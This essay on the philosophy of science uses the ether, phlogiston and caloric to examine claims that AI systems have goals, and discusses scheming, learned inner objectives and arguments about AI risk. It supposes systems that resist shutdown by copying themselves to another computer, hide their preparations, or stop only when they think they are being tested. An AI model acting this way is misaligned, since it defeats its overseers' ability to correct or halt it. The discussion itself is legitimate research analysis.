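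The tangent formula makes Saatsi's case stronger. Here part of the vibration is perpendicular to the surface, and Fresnel applied his no-slip condition only to the part along the surface. In a real solid the perpendicular movements must match too, or the material would tear open or overlap. But in Fresnel's solution the perpendicular movement just outside the glass is $n^2$ times the movement just inside, or 2.25 times if $n$ is 1.5. An elastic solid couldn't do this, but the perpendicular part of an electric field changes by exactly this factor at the surface of glass. So the tangent formula didn't follow from the ether Fresnel believed in. He got it by using conditions that light does obey and leaving out one that a solid ether would have had to obey.

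This helps realists, because it means that the tangent formula's success was never due to the solid ether. It is less helpful for judging in advance which parts of a theory will survive, because physicists in Fresnel's time could see the mismatch but took it as a reason to look for a better solid.

### Two recent versions

Gyenis (2025) reverses the historical argument in *Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction*. Gyenis puts regions of space and time in the same group if the same models of a theory fit what is observable in them. This grouping is the theory's empirical structure. A later theory refines an earlier one if it separates every pair of regions that the earlier theory separated, and perhaps others. For example, caloric theorists described a cold iron bar and a hot one differently, so any theory that refines theirs must also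 do so.

Gyenis argues that earlier theories of physics have stood in this relation to later ones, and infers that present theories will stand in it to future ones. This optimistic induction is compatible with the pessimistic one, because physicists may discard every entity in a theory and still preserve all the observable distinctions it drew. The argument adds a claim about the future that doesn't depend on finding the right equations to compare. But the claim concerns only observable differences, so it gives someone who wonders whether electrons exist no more help than van Fraassen does.

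Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, compares rival descriptions instead of successive ones. Structural realists usually infer the structure of the world from the mathematics of the best current theory. Profumo thinks more than one mathematical framework can fit the same data, so he looks for what the frameworks have in common. For instance, astronomers have firmly established a mismatch between the matter they can see and the gravity they measure. In his view, the data don't require a particular kind of dark-matter particle to explain that mismatch.

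He makes "what stays the same" precise with the Fisher–Rao metric from statistics, which measures the distance between two versions of a model by how easily one could tell them apart from data. If an instrument has a typical error of $\sigma$ and two nearby versions predict readings that differ by $\delta$, the distance between them is $\delta/\sigma$. Rewriting the model with different variables doesn't change this distance. By the same standard, the distance between the corrected version of Lorentz's theory and Einstein's is zero, because they assign the same probability to every possible observation.

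Profumo's method has an advantage over Worrall's, since it can identify what present theories share without waiting for the next one. But comparing the available theories would not have exposed the ether in 1880, when every well-developed wave theory of light included a material medium. Profumo's method would have excluded the ether only because it excludes everything except patterns in what people can observe, so a physicist who followed it would also have had to exclude the electromagnetic field.

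## Goals as inferred parts of AI systems

We can't see desires, so we infer them from behaviour. When a man runs down a station platform, we suppose that he wants to catch a train because that is the best explanation we can think of for his running. Researchers often explain the behaviour of AI systems in the same way, by supposing that the systems have goals. If a goal is a theoretical entity like the ether, it could fail in the same ways. Philosophers raised this possibility about people decades before the question arose for language models.

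### Churchland's comparison with phlogiston

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argued that our everyday understanding of the mind is a theory, and quite probably a false one. This theory, which he called folk psychology, posits beliefs and desires and has laws so familiar that we hardly notice them. For example, someone who wants a result, believes that a certain action will produce it and is able to act will take that action, unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another way. Churchland expected a completed neuroscience to replace folk psychology and to have no place for beliefs and desires, a view called eliminative materialism.

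He pointed out that folk psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or how infants learn. He thought we were hardly better at explaining behaviour with it than Sophocles was. People also applied it to fewer things than they once had, when they explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. Worst of all, in his view, its categories didn't fit with biology and neuroscience.

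Churchland used phlogiston to answer the functionalists, who hold that a desire is whatever state of the brain has certain causes and leads a person to act in certain ways. He replied that a chemist could have defended phlogiston in the same way, by defining "highly phlogisticated" as whatever state disposes a thing to burn or turn to calx, and adding that many different substances can be in that state. The claim that some things are highly phlogisticated would then be true, like the Ramsey sentence of phlogiston theory, but Stahl would still have been wrong about burning.

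The main reply to eliminativism is that folk psychology works. We constantly use it to predict one another's actions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, defenders of folk psychology say the best explanation is that beliefs and desires exist. This is the no-miracles argument applied to minds. Eliminativists answer, much as Laudan did, that phlogiston theory also seemed successful until chemists had an alternative. Defenders add that a theory can be incomplete without being false. That seems right, since Newton's theory of gravitation doesn't explain sleep either. Churchland's argument from neuroscience is stronger, but it relies on a finished neuroscience that nobody has yet. *In defence of Churchland-style eliminative materialism* (Tümkaya, 2022) still argues for the position.

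Beliefs and desires might also turn out to be like Bohr's electrons, which exist but don't fit his description. Stephen Stich, a former eliminativist, came to doubt that anyone has a principled way to say how much of a theory must be wrong before we should conclude that its posits don't exist, a difficulty that also arose over the ether.

Even if folk psychology is true of people, it may not be true of AI systems, just as it wasn't true of the wind.

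### Three claims about an AI system's goal

People who say that an AI system has a goal may be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Reliable outcome | The system brings about a certain outcome in a wide range of circumstances |
| Steering representation | Something inside the system represents that outcome and steers its behaviour towards it |
| Goal component | A distinct part of the system represents the objective and directs the rest of the system towards it |

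A simple thermostat may contain only a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. It reliably keeps the room at about 20 °C, but nothing in it represents that temperature in any interesting sense. A digital thermostat stores the number 20. If someone changes that number to 18, the same machinery will keep the room at 18 °C, so the stored number is a goal component.

A representation that steers a system need not be a separate part of it. For example, a neural network that has learned to drive a van back to one particular depot may contain a pattern of activity that tracks the depot's direction and makes the van turn that way. But the network might have no place where an engineer could enter a different address, because everything it has learned about driving depends on that one destination.

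Nor does a goal component guarantee the outcome. A digital thermostat with a broken boiler still stores the number 20.

### What consistent choices can show

Economists often use a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, to describe what someone wants. Suppose a system chooses A over B, B over C and A over C. We can assign 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C, and say that the system always picks the option with the highest utility.

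Gambles make the numbers more informative. Suppose that the system treats getting B for certain as equal to a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C. If we set $u(A) = 1$ and $u(C) = 0$, then

$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a system whose choices satisfy a few consistency conditions chooses as if it were calculating the average utility of each gamble and taking the highest. One condition is that a system that prefers A to B and B to C does not also prefer C to A.

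The theorem shows that the system chooses as if it had utilities, but it constructs those numbers from the choices, so it can't show whether the system contains them. The numbers also aren't unique. If we double every utility and add 5, then A, B and C get 7, 6.4 and 5, which describe the choices equally well. A machine that looked up every answer in an enormous table would have the same utility function as one that made the same choices by weighing the consequences. Newman raised a similar objection to Russell.

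Ten options form 45 pairs, so a system choosing between the two options in each pair could produce $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, patterns of choice. Only about 3.6 million of these, or one in ten million, fit a ranking from best to worst. If a system's choices are consistent enough to fit a ranking, that is unlikely to be an accident and needs an explanation, but the explanation need not be a goal.

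Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this idea to language models. They examined choices across diverse scenarios to see whether a model's stated preferences could fit one consistent utility function. They report that the preferences become more coherent as models become more capable, and conclude that value systems emerge in the models.

They also ask whether models merely parrot opinions or have values that shape their decisions. Consistent answers cannot settle this. Human writing contains plenty of evidence that people prefer health to illness and wealth to poverty, and a model that had learned this well would answer consistently even if its answers had no influence on anything else it did. A more capable model would presumably be more consistent. Consistency is therefore evidence of a reliable pattern in what models say when asked to choose. Showing that a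 representation steers the models requires evidence about what happens inside them.

### The learned inner objective

Engineers don't usually write a goal into a neural network. They choose a way of scoring its outputs, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the score. The 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that this process might produce a network with an objective of its own, called a mesa-objective, which could differ from the score. It describes such a system as searching through possibilities for those that score highly on an "objective function that is explicitly represented within the system" (quoted in Belrose and Pope, 2024, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*).

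A mesa-objective is a theoretical entity. "Risks from Learned Optimization" proposed it as an unobserved part of a trained system, with definite properties, to explain how the system might behave in new situations.

A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay brought up an experiment that makes such an inner part plausible. Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. An inner objective of reaching the right-hand end would explain this, but so would a set of habits for moving right and getting past obstacles, with no representation of the end. Stahl's experiment with charcoal and acid likewise had more than one possible explanation.

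Putting the coin elsewhere in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed the problem. This doesn't settle the question either, since training could have changed an objective or a habit. The experiment gives good evidence about which outcome the program reliably brought about, but much weaker evidence about why.

### The dispute over goal realism

Belrose and Pope were attacking an argument that AI systems are likely to scheme, which means behaving well during training in order to pursue other ends later. The argument, which Joe Carlsmith discusses in his report *Scheming AIs*, is that a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a system that behaves well for honest reasons needs a fairly specific one, so there are "more" possible schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post that revisits the dispute, gives the general form: if there are many more Xs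 than Ys to draw from, and no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

Belrose and Pope answer that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Almost every function that fits a set of 992 addition examples gets most other sums wrong, yet a network can learn addition from those examples, so training evidently doesn't pick functions at random.

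One could reply that counting goals might be legitimate even if counting behaviours is not, because training sets the goal and the goal then produces the behaviour. This requires what Carlsmith calls a "goal slot", separate from the machinery for achieving goals, so that changing the slot's contents would immediately redirect the machinery. Carlsmith was describing how some people talk about schemers, and he didn't claim that real systems are built this way.

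Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental. They defend goal reductionism, according to which an AI system learns many habits that different situations activate, and talk of a goal is just a way to summarise the resulting behaviour. They count Churchland as an ally, but he expected science to replace the whole vocabulary, whereas a goal reductionist can keep using the word "goal" as a convenient summary. Belrose later explained that this part of their essay was "an argument in the alternative", meant for readers who still thought some form of counting was legitimate.

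They argue that a goal slot would be inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to store a great deal of information irrelevant to its current one and couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. They add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained modules. This is a fair reason not to assume a goal slot, but it doesn't show that training never produces one, because evolution also shaped whole animals and still gave them distinct organs.

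They also argue that an inner objective might not matter much even if it existed. They imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for many operation plans, has a second program estimate the chance that each plan will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With more plans to choose from, the system would find ones that exploit mistakes in the second program, such as telling the staff to clean the operating theatre constantly and never perform any surgery. It wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital's managers, so it would be wrong to conclude that it will do anything to avoid lawsuits.

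This example shows convincingly that a goal component may not produce the outcome its name suggests. But the imaginary system does have one. If an engineer replaced the lawsuit estimator with a cost estimator, the system would start choosing plans that looked cheap. The example also offers little reassurance, since the hospital stops operating on people.

Belrose and Pope suspect that much of the appeal of goal realism comes from "a trick of language". When someone calls part of an AI system an objective, readers imagine that the system wants something. The word "reward" has the same effect. In training, reward is a number that controls how the program adjusts the network. The network may or may not end up representing that number or doing anything to increase it. Like Lavoisier's "acid-former", the word has a theory built into it. A neutral name makes it easier to ask whether the theory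 is true, though it doesn't refute it.

The most serious objection to goal reductionism is that people seem to be a counterexample. Someone who goes out for milk and finds the shop shut will try another shop, borrow some from a neighbour or look up opening hours. These actions have little in common except that each could end with milk in the fridge. A representation of the milk explains them better than a list of habits does, and one can accept this without being a goal realist about everything. A goal reductionist can also reduce goals to mechanisms in the brain rather than to behaviour. In a footnote, Belrose and Pope acknowledge this possibility and answer that a goal cannot change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation. That is plausible, but it is also true of the temperature setting stored in a digital thermostat, which is a real part of the device.

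A reductionist can reply that their case is stronger for AI, because some training methods directly make particular actions more or less probable. This explains how the network acquired its tendencies, but not what produces them now. Representing an outcome might be an efficient way for the network to produce many successful actions.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but in its natural surroundings it would catch just as many by snapping at small black dots. Fodor thought that natural selection therefore couldn't determine which of the two the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that there is no precise fact to determine, and that training only has to produce the right behaviour in situations the system is likely to meet. This seems true of frogs in ponds. In the video game, however, it didn't matter during training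 whether the system aimed to go right or to collect the coin, but it did once someone moved the coin. Belrose and Pope admit that goal reductionism leaves open which of a system's patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations.

### Measuring the pursuit of a goal

A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities towards a given goal. Suppose a model can accurately compare prices in ten shops when asked to do only that, but checks just two when asked to buy the cheapest kettle. It isn't fully using its ability. The researchers measured goal-directedness on four main tasks and found that most models are not fully goal-directed.

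This is a better measure than success alone, since an able model can succeed without trying hard. It still measures behaviour, and it is relevant to how reliably a model brings about a requested outcome. The word "willingness" can mislead, because combining several skills may be harder than using them one at a time, and a model can fall short for that reason whatever its motives. The researchers also note that full goal-directedness isn't always desirable. Many ethical principles require people not to use every available means to an end.

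Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by doing things that serve no goal at all. They run a model repeatedly on a task and divide its error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They call the share that comes from variance error-incoherence. For a task with a numerical answer and squared errors, this is

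$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

Suppose we tell two AI assistants to spend exactly £100. The first spends £120 every time, so its bias is 20 and its variance is 0. The second spends £80 half the time and £120 the other half, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 400. Both have an average squared error of 400, but the incoherence is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Only the first looks as if it might be aiming at something other than £100.

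Across all the tasks and frontier models the researchers measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and the researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence.

This is evidence against explaining those failures by a stable unintended goal, but it isn't evidence that the models have no goals. A darts player whose throws scatter evenly around the bullseye is clearly aiming at it, even though all of his error is variance. Incoherence can also rise while a system improves, because it measures variance as a proportion of total error. If the squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and the variance stays at 1, the total error falls from 10 to 2, but the incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Like the work of Everitt and colleagues, these results concern reliable outcomes and don't settle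 what the models represent.

### Motives inferred from transcripts

Much of the evidence for scheming consists of transcripts in which a model appears to plan to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the best-known attempt, the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, and later concluded from videotapes that Nim had largely been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They urge researchers who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

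The comparison is apt because imitation is also an obvious alternative explanation for the behaviour of language models, whose training data contain many stories about scheming machines and people. But a model that imitates a schemer well enough may do the same damage as one with a hidden objective, so the possibility of imitation weakens claims about inner structure more than warnings about behaviour. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used logs to infer what had motivated OpenAI's agents to attack another company. Such an inference can support a claim about what outcome the agents were pursuing without showing what represented that outcome inside them.

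### Looking for a goal inside

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems become more capable. A system with a harmful objective might behave helpfully because doing so serves that objective. This is a reason to examine a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour, as the paper sets out to do.

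Long before language models existed, philosophers disagreed about whether such representations could be found in neural networks. William Ramsey, Stich and Joseph Garon argued in 1990 that some networks distribute information so widely that no separate structure in them represents anything specific. They thought that if human memory works this way, nothing in the brain is a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied that a sophisticated enough analysis can identify pieces of stored information that affect what a network does. If they are right, a steering representation could exist even if nobody could point to the part that contains it. A goal component would be harder to reconcile with such a network.

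To find out whether a representation steers behaviour, researchers have to change it. In the van example, they could first look for activity that indicates the direction of the depot. Finding it wouldn't be enough, because a network can contain information it doesn't use, just as a theory can contain claims that its predictions don't depend on. If they then alter the activity so that it corresponds to a depot on the left, and the van turns left, the representation has at least some influence on the steering. To show that there is a goal component, they would have to enter many destinations and find that the van drives to each as skilfully as before.

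Such experiments would be much better evidence than behaviour alone, but researchers could still misinterpret them, as Priestley misinterpreted his reduction of lead. Researchers who change a network's internal activity and see the expected behaviour should check what else they changed, since they may have disabled a habit that kept the van on its old course.

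## What the failed entities imply for predictions about advanced AI

Researchers can run experiments like these only on systems that exist. Many predictions about AI concern systems that nobody has built, and some of them begin with a claim about what those systems will contain. The history of the ether suggests an argument for treating such claims with caution:

1. Precise novel predictions seemed to support the ether, and the ether did not exist.
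2. Claims about the inner structure of future AI systems have less evidence behind them.
3. The weaker the evidence for a theoretical entity, the less confident anyone should be that it exists.
4. Therefore nobody should be as confident of these claims as Maxwell was of the ether.

Maxwell said that there could be no doubt about the ether, which turned out not to exist. Such failures rule out little more than near-certainty in predictions about advanced AI, and they don't show that the predictions are false.

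People who work on AI safety have drawn similar comparisons. One online forum post likened the field to alchemy shortly before it became chemistry, and suggested that researchers may have to find their own phlogiston before they can find their oxygen. This use of the history is more hopeful, and it has some merit, since phlogiston chemists were right that burning and rusting are the same kind of process.

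### Whether the comparison is fair

A critic would be largely right to object that the ether had less support than the first premise suggests, because waves alone explain the bright spot, so it was never good evidence for a medium. But this makes the lesson more useful. Good physicists believed for decades that their predictions supported the ether, and people who predict the behaviour of AI systems could make the same mistake. Physicists also inferred atoms and electrons in much the same way and were right. This is consistent with the argument, which requires only one case in which impressive evidence misled people.

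The second premise is harder to dispute. The best candidate for a novel prediction is probably the 2019 warning that a trained network might competently pursue something other than what its designers scored it on. The coin game later illustrated this, but a set of habits would also explain the network's behavior there, and the warning gave no numbers. The hypothesis of an inner objective doesn't seem to have produced anything as precise as Fresnel's formula for light in moving water.

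AI systems are easier to experiment on than the ether was. Physicists could not pump the ether out of a jar to see whether light still crossed it, but engineers can change one part of a neural network while leaving the others alone. They can also read every number in the network and run it repeatedly on the same input. This is a good reason to expect researchers to settle questions about goals faster than physicists settled the question of the ether.

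But someone can read all the numbers in a network without knowing what they do. Priestley could see inside his glass receiver and still wrongly thought the hydrogen had gone into the lead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines attempts to explain networks by their internal workings. It concedes that there may be no clear test of whether a proposed feature of a network, such as a pattern of activity that stands for a colour, is real. It uses the no-miracles argument to support belief in such features, so it also has to account for caloric and the ether.

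Examining the internal workings of current AI systems can help us predict how future ones will behave only if the two work similarly inside. A new training method could make them very different.

A prediction about AI, unlike a claim about the ether, can also come true because engineers deliberately build a system that fits it. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. The networks got almost all the training examples right but did no better than chance on the others. An ordinary network shown for comparison got 98.5 per cent of the unfamiliar examples right, although the internal numbers of the two kinds of network were usually quite similar. If a company says it will build a planner with a separate store for its objective, we can be fairly confident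 that the planner will have a goal component.

We can be much less confident about a component that engineers expect training to produce than about one they design. Goldstein's group trained for behaviour they could score. Two inner structures that produce the same behaviour on every training example receive the same score. Training a system to act as if it had a certain goal therefore doesn't guarantee that it has a component representing that goal.

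### Resisting shutdown without a final goal

One common prediction is that an advanced system will have a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and will resist shutdown because it knows it can't achieve that goal while off. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports a related 2008 argument by Omohundro that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions and prevent other agents from corrupting them.

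Realists use Vickers's test on predictions that have already succeeded, checking whether a weaker claim would have been enough to derive them. The test can also show what a prediction depends on before anyone knows whether the prediction is true.

Suppose developers train a system on long tasks and reward it for finishing them. During these tasks programs crash, passwords expire and websites go down, so training strengthens whatever gets the system past these interruptions. Then somebody tries to switch the system off halfway through a task. If it treats this like any other interruption, it will look for a way around it, perhaps by starting a copy of itself on another computer. A tendency to remove obstacles to finishing what it has started is enough to make the system do this, even if it has no final goal. A system with a final goal would usually have the same tendency.

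"The system is disposed to resist shutdown" would yield the same prediction but explain nothing. The weaker claim, that the system tends to remove obstacles, also explains the system's responses to crashed programs and expired passwords, and researchers can test it on those without waiting for a dangerous case.

Dropping the assumption of a final goal makes some predictions harder to support, though. A system with a final goal has a reason to resist a shutdown planned for next month, even if it has no task in hand, and to hide its preparations. The weaker claim mainly predicts resistance in the middle of a task. A final goal would also explain why a system might acquire money or protect its objective from change. Without that assumption, each of these predictions needs its own argument. Peters objects that Vickers's test breaks up theories that unify many predictions, and the same objection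 applies here.

The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If the cause is a habit, developers may be able to remove it by rewarding the system for stopping when they ask. The same training might teach a system with a final goal to stop only when it thinks someone is testing it.

Some invented numbers show how much of the prediction can survive. Suppose that someone has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.3 that a particular future system will have a goal component. They think it will resist shutdown with probability 0.6 if it has one and 0.3 if it doesn't. The total probability of resistance is then

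$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.21 = 0.39.$$

If they later learn that the system has no goal component, the probability falls to 0.30, about three-quarters of its earlier value.

This happens only because they thought resistance was fairly likely without a goal component. If they had put that probability at 0.02 instead of 0.3, the total probability of resistance would have been about 0.19, and learning there was no goal component would have cut it to 0.02. Likewise, abandoning the ether left the prediction of the bright spot intact, but not the prediction of Michelson and Morley's fringe shift.

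The first set of numbers also shows how little an act of resistance would reveal about its cause. The goal component accounts for 0.18 of the total of 0.39, so seeing the system resist should raise the credence in a goal component from 0.30 to

$$\frac{0.18}{0.39} \approx 0.46.$$

That is some evidence, but it still leaves a habit or some other cause slightly more likely than not.

### Motives that nobody has listed

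Some arguments about AI motives work by elimination. A system does well in training, which could be because it wants what its designers want, wants a high score, or is scheming. One person argues against the first two and concludes that the system is scheming, while another argues against scheming and concludes that it is safe. Stanford's induction suggests that both may have started from an incomplete list of explanations, as physicists did when they chose between particles of light and waves in a medium.

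The missing possibilities may not be motives in the ordinary sense. A system might pursue one objective when it writes programs and another when it talks to people, or it might imitate whichever kind of character seems to fit the situation. It might also contain something that guides its behaviour but has no name, because nothing like it occurs in people or animals.

The same problem affects attempts to assign equal probabilities to the possibilities. As *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* notes, the result depends on how one divides them. If the options are that a system schemes or that it doesn't, each gets 50 per cent. If we instead divide schemers into 99 kinds by their ultimate goals and count all other systems as one kind, scheming gets 99 per cent. Dividing the other systems more finely would lower the figure again.

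A forecaster can allow for unlisted motives by giving them some probability and treating their effect on behaviour as unknown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the listed motives have a total probability of 0.8, and that a system with one of them has on average a 0.25 chance of resisting shutdown. The listed motives then contribute 0.20 to the probability of resistance. The unlisted motives have the remaining probability of 0.2 and could contribute anything from 0 to 0.20, so the total lies between 0.20 and 0.40. Allowing for unconceived alternatives makes this forecast less precise, but it gives no reason to expect less resistance.

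### Whether different minds converge on the same concepts

Future AI systems would be easier to understand if all capable minds came to share the same concepts. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) suggested that something close to this is happening, with neural networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato, who thought that an ideal reality lies behind what we sense, and related it to convergent realism, the view that Laudan attacked.

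A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its representation of that input. The numbers in one network don't correspond to those in another, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures and the ten captions nearest to its own caption. If three of those captions belong to the ten pictures, the score for that picture is 0.3. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

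They also gave reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations suit a network that has to do many tasks, and a larger network is more likely to find the best one. They proved that certain learning methods would arrive at the same similarities in an idealised world where every picture and sentence captures everything about an event. They acknowledged that real captions leave out most of what is in a picture.

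This hope resembles structural realism, because the networks would share relations among inputs while their internal numbers differed. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) likens researchers who speak of discovering the factors behind their data to structural realists such as Worrall.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models converge on common meanings, including subtle distinctions that match human judgements. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić's *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) showed that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Larger networks have longer lists of numbers and more layers to compare, and both can increase agreement by chance. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions, measured the agreement that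 remained, and used it to correct the scores. The correlation with language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours. They concluded that networks increasingly agree about which things are neighbours but not about how far apart they are.

Even agreement about neighbours may be coarse. In a collection of about a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), the agreement score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In their example, the vision model matches a car with another car in the same pose, while the language model matches it with a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Agreement stayed stable when they let the number of neighbours grow with the collection,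 so the networks seem to share broad categories.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) looked beyond close neighbours. It joined all the items in a collection with the shortest possible set of links, then compared these links across networks. The links matched better among more capable models, but this improvement faded as the comparison required the links' lengths to match more closely. This is about as much as a structural realist could hope for, since the networks matched in relations but much less in quantities.

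*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the disagreement between vision and language models comes from the data and will remain however large the models become. A vision model gave two city scenes a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. Their captions scored only 0.44, because one described red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire at night. Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". The text models put the right answer in their top ten more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 45 per cent for the vision models.

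Results from newer models also give the hypothesis some support. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that more capable language models still agree better with vision models than less capable ones do if the captions are clear and informative, even when the captions are shortened to a tenth of their length. Agreement between vision and language models reached a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. A language model's score on mathematical problems was not significantly related to its agreement with vision models.

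Together these results support the view that capable networks share broad categories and many relations, but not that they all approach a single representation. The results also provide little evidence about systems that act. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis as largely unexplored for models that predict the results of actions.

Similar structure also doesn't settle what a network represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make this point with Fodor's puzzle, which also arose for the frog and the fly. Suppose a pattern of activity occurs whenever a network sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The pattern might represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it might represent anything that looks like a dog. Finding the same pattern in a second network doesn't show which is right, because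 that network may respond to the horse the same way. Landau and Keren recommend finding out what the rest of the system uses the pattern for. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. Agreement can also come from a shared mistake, as it did when physicists in several countries agreed about the ether.

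Even if an AI system shared all our concepts, we would not know its goals. Two chess players have the same concept of checkmate, but each is trying to checkmate the other. An AI system could have the same concept of being switched off as we do and still seek it, avoid it or be indifferent to it.

### A goal about something that doesn't exist

A system could also have a goal component whose goal refers to nothing real. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a system whose goal depends on its ontology, meaning its model of what the world contains. De Blanc's example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer determines which states it should prefer, a problem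 de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching the structure of the two models. He imagines an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searched for translations between the two models that would let each predict the other's results as accurately as possible. It matched the new right-hand end with the old one, so the agent still had a sensible goal.

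The middle of the new corridor had no exact counterpart in the old one, and the program matched it about equally with the old second and third places. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second place, the translation would have given the new second place a value of 1 and the middle about 0.5. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

Caloric shows how a translation can go wrong. Suppose an engineer in 1840 had built a machine to keep the amount of caloric in an insulated tank constant, and the machine later learned modern physics. If it translates "caloric" as the heat a calorimeter measures, it can let hot and cold water in the tank mix, because the cold water gains the heat that the hot water loses. If it translates "caloric" as entropy, it has to keep them apart, because mixing them creates entropy. Carnot used the word in ways that fit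 both translations, so the machine couldn't choose between them by reading his work.

*Model-based Utility Functions* suggests defining a goal by a description, which the system then matches to objects in the model it has learned. This works if something fits the description well enough. "Whatever carries light" would lead a system from the ether to the electromagnetic field, but nothing would match "the elastic solid that carries light." De Blanc also considers defining goals by the system's own sensory input, which doesn't change when its model does. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about the outside world, and a system might manipulate its input instead.

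Identifying a goal component would therefore not be enough to predict what a system will do after it has learned much more. Researchers would also need to know how it will translate its goal.

### Reassuring theories

The same caution applies to theories that advanced AI will be safe, such as the familiar claim that a language model "only predicts text". In the first stage of training, a program does adjust the network to predict the next piece of text, but this doesn't establish that nothing in the network represents an outcome and steers towards it, as "only" implies. A network might predict the moves in a chess game best by representing the board, and a determined person's actions best by representing that person's goal. If the network's output controls a computer, its prediction of such a person's next action can also carry out that action.

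*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is also confident in places, saying that on the goal-reductionist view "it's easy to predict an AI's goals" because training shapes AI systems to imitate some set of data. But it leaves open which patterns in the data the systems will follow in unfamiliar situations, where a prediction would be most useful. It also argues that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. This is evidence against scheming, but extending it to future systems again requires assuming that they will resemble present ones.

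The essay *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* accepts that AI has ordinary engineering risks but rejects any special fear of it. It argues that words such as "sentience" and "intentionality", as people use them in these discussions, are too poorly defined to support any conclusion. It compares them with "dark matter" and "dark energy", terms that probably refer to something real but that it describes as little more than labels for parts of equations that seem to work. This is a reasonable warning about vocabulary, much like the one about "reward".

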